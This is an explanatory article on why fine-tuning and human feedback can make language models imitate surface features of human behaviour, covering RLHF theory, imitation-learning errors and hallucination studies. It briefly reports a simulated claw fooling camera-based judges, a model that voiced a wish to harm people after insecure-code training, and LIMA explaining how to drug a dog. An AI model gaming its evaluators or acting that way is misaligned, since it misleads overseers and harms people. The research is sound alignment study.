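# Shallow generalisation in language-model training: why fine-tuning and human feedback can produce surface imitation of human behaviour

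## How a chatbot is trained, and four things "shallow" can mean

In language-model training, shallow generalisation is learning that reproduces the visible features of a behaviour but not the rule or value behind it. A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further, using example answers and ratings, to act as a helpful and decent assistant. Because the examples and ratings come largely from people, the model might learn what good human behaviour looks like without learning what produces it.

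A model can arrive at a right answer partly by recognising the question's sentence pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) asked a model "Where is Paris located?" and got the right answer, France. They then asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same sequence of parts of speech, and got France again. To measure the effect, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an openly published model, on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern, and 93% when the researchers swapped key words for their opposites. When they moved the same facts into a sentence pattern from another subject area, accuracy fell to 40%. Nonsense sentences like the Paris one produced the expected answer only 13% of the time, so the model was still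 using the words as well as the pattern. The researchers had deliberately linked sentence patterns to kinds of fact in the training data, but they also found signs of the habit in models they had not trained, including GPT-4o.

The same doubt applies to conduct. An assistant that declines to help with a fraud may be responding to the harm, or to the request's similarity to ones that were paired with refusals in training, and nobody could tell which from ordinary use. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adopts Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance (giving acceptable answers) and moral competence (giving them for morally appropriate reasons). Haas and colleagues warn that a model may copy the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments, which they call the "facsimile problem". The question is how far training on human behaviour produces this facsimile,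 and which part of the training is responsible.

### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. Developers collect a huge, mostly human-written body of text, cut it into tokens (words or parts of words), and adjust the model's internal numbers, θ, so that it predicts each token from the ones before. For a text of T tokens, training pushes down the loss

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to T.

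A token to which the model assigned a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it assigned 1% adds 4.6. The loss depends only on how well the model predicted what somebody wrote next, not on whether the text is true or kind.

Predicting text well takes considerable skill. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model cannot reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without some grasp of multiplication, or a story about two colleagues who want the same job without tracking what each knows and wants. They call the characters a model learns to write this way personas. A persona has fairly stable traits, beliefs and habits of speech, and may come from a real person, a fictional character or an AI in a film. The assistant that users meet is also a persona, which developers shape after pretraining. A base model, which has had only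 pretraining, can already play it roughly if the prompt looks like a conversation with a helpful assistant.

The loss, however, measures how closely the model's output matches human text, not how the model produces it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines what happened inside the company's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One pathway approximated the sum and another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learnt to explain arithmetic from human explanations, but learnt to do arithmetic separately, without such a guide.

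All training after pretraining is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, using the same kind of loss as in pretraining. They do this partly because a model that faithfully predicts human text would give poor advice. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. SFT is imitation, but Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, add that the loss does not depend on where the examples came from. Stronger models or long automated searches can supply them as well as people can, and imitation may then teach the model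 to write things it would hardly ever have written by itself.

Good answers take a lot of work to write but fairly little to compare, so developers also collect comparisons. A rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better one. A reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a numerical output, learns to give each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) that predicts these choices. In the standard version, the chance that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' scores. If the scores are equal, raters choose each answer half the time. If one answer scores a point higher, they choose it about 73% of the time.

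In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to have seen those answers, so the model is learning from a prediction of human approval, and that approval is itself a stand-in for whatever the raters were trying to judge. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the model towards the same objective directly on the raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model.

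In reinforcement learning against automatic checkers, a program replaces the reward model. It might run tests on a piece of code or compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the key. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip the preference stage for reasoning and agent work and go straight from example answers to checkers. Flattery doesn't raise a checker's score, but the score reflects only what the test covers.

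The stages differ greatly in size. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published every step of one modern pipeline. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and a shorter "midtraining" stage covered 100 billion tokens of code, mathematics and general knowledge. The models were then trained on longer documents, and finally with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkers. The larger reasoning model took roughly 56 days to train, of which post-training took about nine, including repeated trial runs. The midtraining data deliberately contained instructions and worked reasoning, so this base model had already been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before post-training began. This makes it harder to separate what pretraining contributes from what post-training adds.

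### What the reward can and cannot change

RLHF does not chase the score alone. Its usual objective is to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here π is the model in training, seen as a set of probabilities over answers y to a prompt x, and π_ref is a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning, normally the SFT model. The first term is the average score. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what happens without the penalty: the best strategy is to write the single highest-scoring text every time. With it, the best possible model is

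π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where ∝ means "equal, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one".

Each answer's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its score. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as updating a prior belief on new evidence, where the old model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. Multiplication can raise or lower a probability but can't make a zero probability positive, so in this sense RLHF reweights what the model could already write.

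The changes can still be large. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) used β = 0.05 in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Suppose the old model gives one answer 99% of the time and a second answer 1% of the time. With that β, the formula makes the two equally likely in the new model if the second answer scores β·ln 99, or about 0.23 points, higher, which corresponds to raters preferring it in only 56% of comparisons. Even a one-in-a-million answer would become as likely as the first if raters preferred it two times in three. Repeating the training allows still larger changes. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a derivation in which k rounds, each starting from the result of the last, have the same optimum as one round with β divided by k.

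In practice, the tighter limit is that training can only reward answers the model produces. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tried to teach several models to recite a film quotation, rewarding only the complete line. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learnt to do so reliably, after about 40 steps without progress. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learnt. This barrier comes from the all-or-nothing reward. Clay and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can teach behaviour the base model had almost no chance of producing, if the reward gives accurate partial credit for getting closer.

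This is one reason researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds knowledge or mostly sharpens what the base model had, as *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) records. Li and Liu's way of framing the question seems the most useful. Almost any string of words has some tiny probability under a language model, so "could already write" means little if taken literally. Li and Liu ask what the model could produce within a realistic number of attempts, and say that post-training creates a capability only when it enlarges that set.

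### Many rules fit the same examples

This training does not determine how a model will generalise, meaning what it will do with a prompt unlike any it was trained on, because a finite set of examples never picks out a single rule. On the data that Shaib and colleagues built, "answer according to what the question means" and "answer according to the sentence pattern" gave the same results. The loss was therefore equally low for both rules and could not favour the first, which the researchers would have wanted.

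The same thing happens with goals. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a program was rewarded for opening boxes in a simple game. Each box took one key. During training there were more boxes than keys, so it always made sense to collect every key. When the researchers made keys outnumber boxes, the program still skilfully collected more keys than it could use. Ngo and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from incompetence in a new situation.

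Sometimes the feedback itself is wrong. Ngo and colleagues also describe a simulated claw that was trained to grasp a ball, with people judging its attempts through a camera. The claw learnt to hover between the camera and the ball, where it looked as if it was grasping the ball, and the judges approved. More varied situations would have exposed the key collector, but the claw's judges needed a better view.

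With language models, the competing rules include whole characters. Marks and colleagues suggest asking, for any training example, what sort of person would give that answer to that prompt. Wrong answers to medical questions could come from someone malicious or someone being sarcastic. Under their persona selection model, post-training mainly selects and refines one of the characters learnt in pretraining, so how a model generalises depends largely on which character the examples suggest.

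Models do often generalise well. Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, and they ran similar tests on following instructions. Models trained with RLHF generalised better to the unfamiliar inputs than those trained with SFT, but their answers to any one prompt varied much less.

### Four senses of "shallow"

People who call post-training shallow may be making any of four claims, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

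One claim is that post-training adds little knowledge or skill and mostly brings out what the model learned in pretraining. The best-known version for fine-tuning on example answers is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that this training teaches mainly style and format. The natural test is to sample a base model many times and see whether the desired answers appear.

"Shallow" can also mean that a tuned model differs from its base model mostly in the first few words of an answer, such as the opening of a refusal, and that the two make nearly the same predictions after that. Researchers can test this by writing a different opening for the model and seeing how it continues.

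A model may also have learnt a surface cue instead of the value its trainers intended, as OLMo 2 did with sentence patterns. Researchers test for this by separating the cue from the meaning. They reword a harmful request, or write a harmless one that keeps the alarming words.

Finally, a model may behave well only in settings like the one it was trained in. In chat, it might respond to the real harm in a request, however the user words it. But given an agentic task, in which it acts through tools over many steps, the same model might take a harmful action that it would refuse to describe in chat.

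A model can be shallow in one of these senses and not in another. The key collector had no pretraining, so it learned everything it could do from training, and it still pursued the wrong thing. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which training a model to write insecure code led it to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. That narrow training had broad effects, however much or little it added to the model. If a base model can already write as a scrupulous person, a little training towards that persona might spread good conduct just as widely. A refusal that depends entirely on its first few words could still follow from an accurate judgement of harm. Such a model would need protection against someone tampering with those words, and training it on more varied harmful requests would help little.

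## Why "do as a human would do" does not name one behaviour

Even a perfect imitator would need to know which human to imitate, and in what circumstances. Written as a probability, its target is

P(action | person, situation, knowledge, motive),

or how likely an action is once the four items to the right of the bar have definite values. "Do as a human would do" gives them none. Training data supplies values only haphazardly. Each human-written text came from a particular person who knew certain things and wanted something, but the text usually records little of this, and a model that learns from it has to average over the possibilities.

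### Which person, and in what position

Suppose 40 people in 100 would treat a burn with cold water, 35 with butter and 25 with ice. The typical person uses cold water. The best-informed person keeps the burn under cool running water for about twenty minutes. The three treatments can't be averaged, and a model that reproduces the whole group's answers will recommend butter 35% of the time.

One person's behaviour varies too. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a "noisy expert", who takes a stray action instead of the intended one in a fraction η of steps. Developers want a model to learn the intended actions, but their recordings include the stray ones. Learning the intended behaviour from a fixed set of recordings can then require a number of them that grows roughly as 1/(1−η)^H, where H is the number of steps in the task. If the expert slips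 at one step in twenty, this factor is about 170 for a 100-step task (only about one recording in 170 contains no slip) and about 28,500 for a 200-step task. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the learner can avoid this exponential growth by attempting the task itself and asking the same noisy expert what to do at each point it reaches.

People with the same knowledge can behave differently because their motives differ. A car dealer and a friend who repairs cars may know exactly the same things about a used car and give opposite advice on buying it. Behaviour also depends on the situation. People write many things after a question, and only some of them are answers. Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a base model may continue a question with more questions, or with a remark about how important the question is.

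What people write can also differ from what they do. Somebody might post online that they would return a lost wallet, then keep the next one they find. Text mostly records what they posted, not what they did. This matters little if the model only discusses wallets, but a good deal if it handles somebody's money.

The hardest condition to specify is the model's own position. A language model has read far more than anyone could, yet it may not know what day it is or whom it is talking to. No person has been in that position, so nobody has demonstrated how to behave in it. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, a forum proposal, aims for the answer a human would give after learning from all the model's training data. That target is clear, but no such human exists to write the examples. People can write answers only to questions they can answer, and the proposal describes the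 risk that a model trained on those answers will keep giving human-like answers where it knows better ones.

Another post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, shows how much a developer would have to specify. It proposes putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio, and recording what they type. The people should be happy and earnestly try to follow instructions. These choices specify who is imitated, in what situation, and much of their motive, but a commenter asks how the imitator would concentrate on the group's values and strategic reasoning without wasting effort on their biases, error tendencies and chance memories. The proposer answers that it would need to predict the group only in situations they will actually meet. Another reply expresses doubt that people, or imitations of them, behave safely in extreme circumstances, which is a separate question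 from whether the target is well defined.

### Imitated falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans released TruthfulQA in 2021 to test how often models repeat common mistakes. They chose its 817 questions because some people answer them wrongly out of superstition or misconception. For example, a model might say that cracking your knuckles a lot will give you arthritis. The best model they tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people. Larger models within a family were generally less truthful, although larger models do better on most other tests. Their explanation was that models that predict human text better also predict human misconceptions better.

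That trend appeared in models with little or no post-training. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that the base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than the company's previous chatbot model, but improved greatly after RLHF. So the larger model had the correct answers available but needed further training to prefer them to the popular ones. TruthfulQA is now a weak test of current models, because its questions and answers have been public for five years and a high score may come partly from having read them. The result still shows that scale alone does not make a model give true answers instead of popular ones.

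### When the annotator knows more than the model

Knowledge is the condition researchers have studied most closely. Suppose annotators, the people who write example answers, answer 90 of every 100 questions confidently because they looked them up, and write "I don't know" for the other 10. The model knows the answers to 50. The examples don't show that the annotators looked anything up, so the model learns to sound confident about as often as they did. If it declines 10 of the 50 questions it doesn't know, it must invent answers to the other 40.

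This is the best case. If the 10 questions that the annotators couldn't answer are spread evenly over what the model does and doesn't know, the model will invent 45 answers and decline 5 questions that it could have answered. Better prediction won't help, because for a question outside the model's knowledge, the most accurate forecast is that the annotator will probably give one of several likely names. Drawing an answer from that forecast produces a confident guess.

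Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, gives the general form. ("Behaviour cloning" means training on recorded demonstrations to predict what the demonstrator did, as SFT does.) If h stands for the facts that the human saw and the model didn't, then

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h).

Drawing a reply x from the left-hand side is the same as guessing h and then replying as if one had observed it. A model that knows more than its demonstrator makes the opposite error, asking for information it doesn't need or giving an answer as poor as the demonstrator's. Errors can arise even when the two know the same facts. For example, a model that is worse than its demonstrator at mental arithmetic will use a calculator too rarely.

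The argument became widely known through a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, which Goldberg wrote up at greater length. In one of Schulman's examples, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, an annotator writes "Solo" when asked for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model learned that fact in pretraining, the example trains it to report what it has learned. Otherwise, the same correct answer trains it to guess a film title. The annotator can't tell which will happen, because nobody has a list of the facts the model has learned.

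Goldberg concludes that questions of fact require reinforcement learning. In this kind of training the model produces its own answers. Invented answers are usually wrong and score badly, so in the long run the model scores better by using information it has learned or by abstaining. He adds that training can't reward "I don't know" if the model never produces it, so some example answers must introduce the phrase first. Schulman similarly held that examples can teach a model how to express doubt and that reinforcement learning can teach it when to do so.

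A commenter on Goldberg's post objected that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, found fewer hallucinations (invented statements) after SFT than in the base model or after RLHF. But the paper measured this on tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains the facts. Goldberg's argument concerns questions that the model must answer from memory, so the finding doesn't refute it, though it does show that "SFT causes hallucination" is too broad.

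### Tests of the knowledge-gap argument

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first measured which factual questions Google's base model PaLM 2-S could already answer. For each question they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples, and for each prompt they took the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They called a fact "unknown" if none of these 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

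The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did almost no harm. Longer training did much more harm. A model fine-tuned only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at the early stopping point and 25.8% once it had memorised its training set. On questions that the base model had always got right, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A linear fit described the effect well, and predicted that a model starting at about 37% accuracy would gain about 7 points from learning a training set of known facts and lose about 8 from learning one of unknown facts. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data, so learning where obscure places are could damage answers about who founded a company.

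Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learnt to answer without relying on its knowledge. Their measurements fit that reading but don't establish it. The models answered every question both before and after the harmful training, but were right less often afterwards. A model might be wrong more often because it has lost facts, without having become more willing to guess. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reproduces the result and favours this second explanation. It attributes the errors to interference, in which new facts disturb stored facts with overlapping meanings. Training methods that limit the disturbance reduced the errors while still letting the model learn the new facts, which would be surprising if the errors came from a general habit of making things up.

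Other findings fit the original argument better. Gekhman and colleagues describe work by Kang and colleagues (2024), who found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions in the way their training examples responded to unfamiliar questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites another study in which newly learnt answers became more likely even in irrelevant contexts, which looks more like interference. Both mechanisms probably operate. The percentages in the worked example follow from the mechanism Kang and colleagues found, since they depend on what the examples teach the model to do when it doesn't know.

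In the most direct test of the remedy, Gekhman and colleagues took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced those answers with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions that the model chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, and longer training no longer lowered it. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so correct answers fell from 43% to about 36% of all questions, while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use, but it shows that example answers can teach a model to decline when somebody has first measured what it knows.

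Gekhman and colleagues note that the makers of Llama 3, Meta's openly published model, applied this idea by matching its instruction examples to what it had learnt in pretraining. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares several ways of doing this and cites studies that found the same harm from unknown facts in long answers and in general instruction data. Pressure to guess comes from tests as well as annotators. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests penalise admitting ignorance, so a model tuned to do well on them gains by guessing, as a student does in an exam with no marks off for wrong answers.

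### Experts who see what the learner cannot

The same problem appears outside language, wherever an expert acts on information the learner can't see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert is told which box holds the prize and opens it. The learner studies recordings that leave out what the expert was told. In them, the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

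The learner has now learnt two correct probabilities, P(box 1) = ½ and P(prize | box opened) = 1. As a spectator it predicts perfectly, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. When the learner acts, it follows the first probability and picks a box at random. It then applies the second and concludes that the prize must be inside, although the true chance is ½. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, because the learner has treated its own guess as evidence about the world.

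Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to treat the learner's own actions as interventions, which in causal notation means replacing P(prize | a) with P(prize | do(a)). The expert's choice depended on the prize's location, so it is evidence of where the prize is. The learner's choice did not depend on the location, so the probability stays at ½ until the box is open, and only then may the learner draw conclusions from what it finds. A language model would make the equivalent mistake if it invented a fact and then relied on it for the rest of the conversation. They imagine a fast-food assistant that announces cheeseburgers, is corrected to tacos, agrees, and announces cheeseburgers again when next asked.

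Giving a learner more information can also make it learn the wrong behaviour. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car that learns to brake from recordings of a human driver. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the learner can see the light, it may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the driver's braking in the recordings almost perfectly, but it is useless on the road because the light stays off until the learner brakes. If the dashboard is covered, the learner has to rely on what made the driver brake, such as a pedestrian in the road.

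De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in several simple control tasks and video games by displaying the previous action on the screen. In Pong, the learner that saw this cue predicted unseen recordings of the expert better than the learner that didn't, but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A learner that could see the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that couldn't, but scored 6.5 on the test's collision measure against the other's 3.4. The usual check on whether a model has learnt from demonstrations is how well it predicts held-out human data, and in both cases this check did not reveal the fault.

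The remedy was to find out which cues mattered, either by asking the expert about well-chosen situations or by testing different versions of the learner. Later work also uses other information about the demonstrator. *GABRIL* (2025), which still describes causal confusion as a common problem, uses records of where people looked as they acted. Language models can also encounter misleading cues like the brake light in text, as OLMo 2 did with sentence patterns.

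### How small errors grow

Even an imitator that copies the right person, has full information and faces no misleading cues makes occasional mistakes, and each mistake changes the situation it acts in next. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

A learner might choose wrongly at one step in a thousand (ε = 0.001) in situations the expert gets into, on a task of 100 steps (T = 100). If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the learner would average εT = 0.1 mistakes per task, or one in every ten tasks. But a mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where no demonstration shows what to do. The learner has about a 9.5% chance of going wrong somewhere in the 100 steps, typically around the middle. If every step after the first mistake is also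 wrong, the expected number of wrong steps is about 4.9, nearly fifty times the earlier 0.1. The general upper bound is εT², which here is 10. Doubling the length of the task doubles εT but quadruples εT².

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduces DAgger, a way to avoid this. The learner attempts the task, and the expert marks what they would have done in each situation it reached. The learner then trains on all the examples collected so far and tries again. Its data now include the situations its own mistakes lead to and how to recover from them. The bound becomes uεT, where ε is the error rate on the learner's own path and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If recovery takes at most three steps, the bound in the example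 falls from 10 to 0.3.

Correction helps this much only when the learner can recover from its mistakes. A driver can steer back after drifting out of lane but not after going over a cliff, and in the second case u may be as large as T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no method avoids the quadratic growth, even if the learner can query the expert freely.

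For a language model, every token is an action, and everything it has written so far becomes part of its next input. An answer of 1,000 tokens with the same error rate would have a bound of εT² = 1,000, which allows every token to be wrong. Models do much better than this. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) offers an explanation. It proves that for imitation with the log loss, the kind used in pretraining and SFT, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between learner and expert did not widen as tasks got longer. Small experiments with text generation gave broadly similar, though less tidy, results.

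This leaves the older bound intact, since εT² takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues showed that a longer demonstration can also teach more, so the error rate may fall as tasks lengthen. Their main result assumes that the total reward for a task has a fixed maximum and that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour from what it observes. The second assumption fails when an annotator has looked up the answer. It also fails for the noisy expert of Sriraman and colleagues, if the aim is to match that expert's better performances. Compounding error is therefore a weaker objection to human imitation in general than it seemed in 2010, but it remains as strong where the demonstrator knew more than the learner or performed worse than the developers want.

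### How much a prompt can settle

A prompt can fill in some of the missing conditions. It can ask for the advice of a burns nurse, say that the reader is a frightened parent, and supply the relevant guidelines. Ortega and colleagues accept that if what the learner observes is rich enough to reveal what the expert knew, imitation conditioned on it works and the delusion has little room to arise. TruthfulQA gives some support too. The best score in the original study came from a prompt about a professor with instructions to research each answer, avoid common myths and decline to comment unless certain. That prompt specified a person, a motive and a state of knowledge, but the model still scored 36 points below people.

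A prompt works best for specifying the person, the situation and the motive, which its writer can usually describe. It helps less with knowledge, and asking for an expert may even widen the gap between what the model knows and what the person it imitates knows. If experts answer 98 questions in 100 and the model can answer only 50 correctly, it would have to invent 48 answers to match their confidence, compared with 40 to match the annotators'. The prompt can instead tell the model to answer only when it knows the answer, but this relies on the model's ability to recognise when it does. Schulman thought models could do this at least for simple questions, and the relabelling experiment suggests that training can strengthen this ability.

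Gao objects that missing context causes no visible failure. People leave a great deal unsaid, and if the prompt omits something the human demonstrator would have known, the model guesses and carries on. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tests something close to this by asking recent models some questions that left out what they referred to. The models sometimes asked for clarification. When they did answer, 52% of their answers were wrong, and only 27 of 471 (5.7%) began by stating an assumption or pointing out that something was missing. Hedges such as "probably" appeared in 27% of the wrong answers to these questions and 22% of the wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all questions, hedging was a weak sign of error: 64% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40% of unhedged ones.

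No prompt can point to demonstrations by a person in the model's own position, because there are none. *Imitative Generalisation* proposes a way to construct that person's judgements. Its example is a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky happens to stand on snow. A model might learn that a white foreground means "husky" and misjudge a husky on grass. The method searches for written instructions that score well both on how plausible people find them and on how well people following them would reproduce the known labels. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" does well on both, while people would find "look for white pixels" implausible. People then use the best instructions to label new photographs, and the model learns from those labels. In effect, people label the new photographs as if they had studied all the original data themselves. The post presents this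 as a research proposal with serious open problems, the largest being that some of what a model learns, such as how proteins fold, may not fit into instructions that a person could read.

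## What fine-tuning on examples adds to a pretrained model

Supervised fine-tuning uses very little text compared with pretraining, so it may do little more than teach a model how to present what it has already learnt. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment (here meaning post-training) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people, meaning which of the many ways of writing it has already learnt. If the hypothesis is right, a base model can already follow the question "How do I cook an omelette?" with a good recipe, and fine-tuning mainly makes that the usual response. A fairly small set of examples should then be enough, a prediction Zhou and colleagues could test.

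### A thousand examples

LIMA is Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model fine-tuned on 1,000 prompts with good answers, about 750,000 tokens in all. Its training used no reinforcement learning. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

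Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases (18% wins and 25% ties), as Google Bard's in 58%, and as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. Increasing the number of examples 16-fold did not improve a smaller model's answers, as graded by ChatGPT. LIMA's training set contained no conversations of more than one turn, and adding 30 raised the share of excellent replies in test conversations from 45% to 76%. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the model had learnt to converse in pretraining and needed only a few examples to bring this ability out.

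The experiment showed only that people liked the answers. Zhou and colleagues reported no scores on standard tests of mathematics, coding or factual knowledge, where a wrong answer gets no credit however well it is presented. GPT-4, Bard and DaVinci003 also had different base models from LIMA, so those comparisons mix the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. A version of Alpaca fine-tuned on 52,000 examples did share LIMA's base model, and raters preferred LIMA to it more often than the reverse. This is good evidence that a thousand careful examples can beat many careless ones, but it does not show that adding further careful examples would not improve the model.

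LIMA's training set included 13 examples of declining all or part of a harmful request, but the model still handled such requests inconsistently. It answered 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but when a user planned to drug a neighbour's barking dog, it suggested a drug and explained how to give it.

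### Style without the ability behind it

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training imitators with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the imitators did no better than their base models on tests of factual knowledge, coding and exam questions, and more imitation data did not help.

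The imitators had learnt ChatGPT's manner. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator 81%. ChatGPT did so 83% of the time when asked a second time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, Gudibande and colleagues asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitator both gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the imitator's answer was completely wrong. A rater who didn't know the field would have struggled to tell which answer to trust.

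Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better than imitating it broadly. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 and ChatGPT scored 31. Training the base model on broad ChatGPT conversations lowered its score to 15, while training it on about 6,000 short questions and answers like those in the test raised it to 27. Gudibande and colleagues took this to mean that imitation can transfer a specific ability if the data cover it densely enough. The result is harder to interpret because the scoring counts only answers that match the reference exactly. A chatty reply containing the right name could be marked wrong, so some of the fall and rise may reflect format instead of knowledge.

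Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested LIMA's data in a similar way. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the thousand LIMA examples and another on a thousand worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged the two sets of answers using the LIMA study's instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time, so an evaluation like LIMA's would have favoured the model that was much worse at mathematics.

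### Does more fine-tuning add skill?

Raghavendra and colleagues also varied the number of examples, up to 10,000, for mathematics, coding, following instructions and questions that take several steps. Scores followed a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where P is the score, D the number of examples, and b a constant for each model and task. Every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor. If b were 4, for instance, doubling the data would raise the score by 19% of its current value. The curve has to flatten eventually, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, but within the range they tested it showed no sign that a small set was enough.

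A hundred examples removed most of the layout errors, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the training data grew to the full set of 7,500 mathematics problems. The hypothesis therefore fits how the model learned style much better than how it learned mathematics, which it describes poorly. It is less clear whether the extra examples taught the model to reason or to use its existing reasoning more dependably, and Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts before training and 90% afterwards has improved greatly, even though it could already produce the solution.

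*Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, favours this second account but rejects the word "superficial". It compares the base model to a Formula 1 car's chassis and engine, which a team keeps all season while making the car much faster in other ways. In its example, better post-training raised a small open model's average test score from 35 to 48 with almost no change to pretraining. It adds that it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new, because the pretraining data may have contained it.

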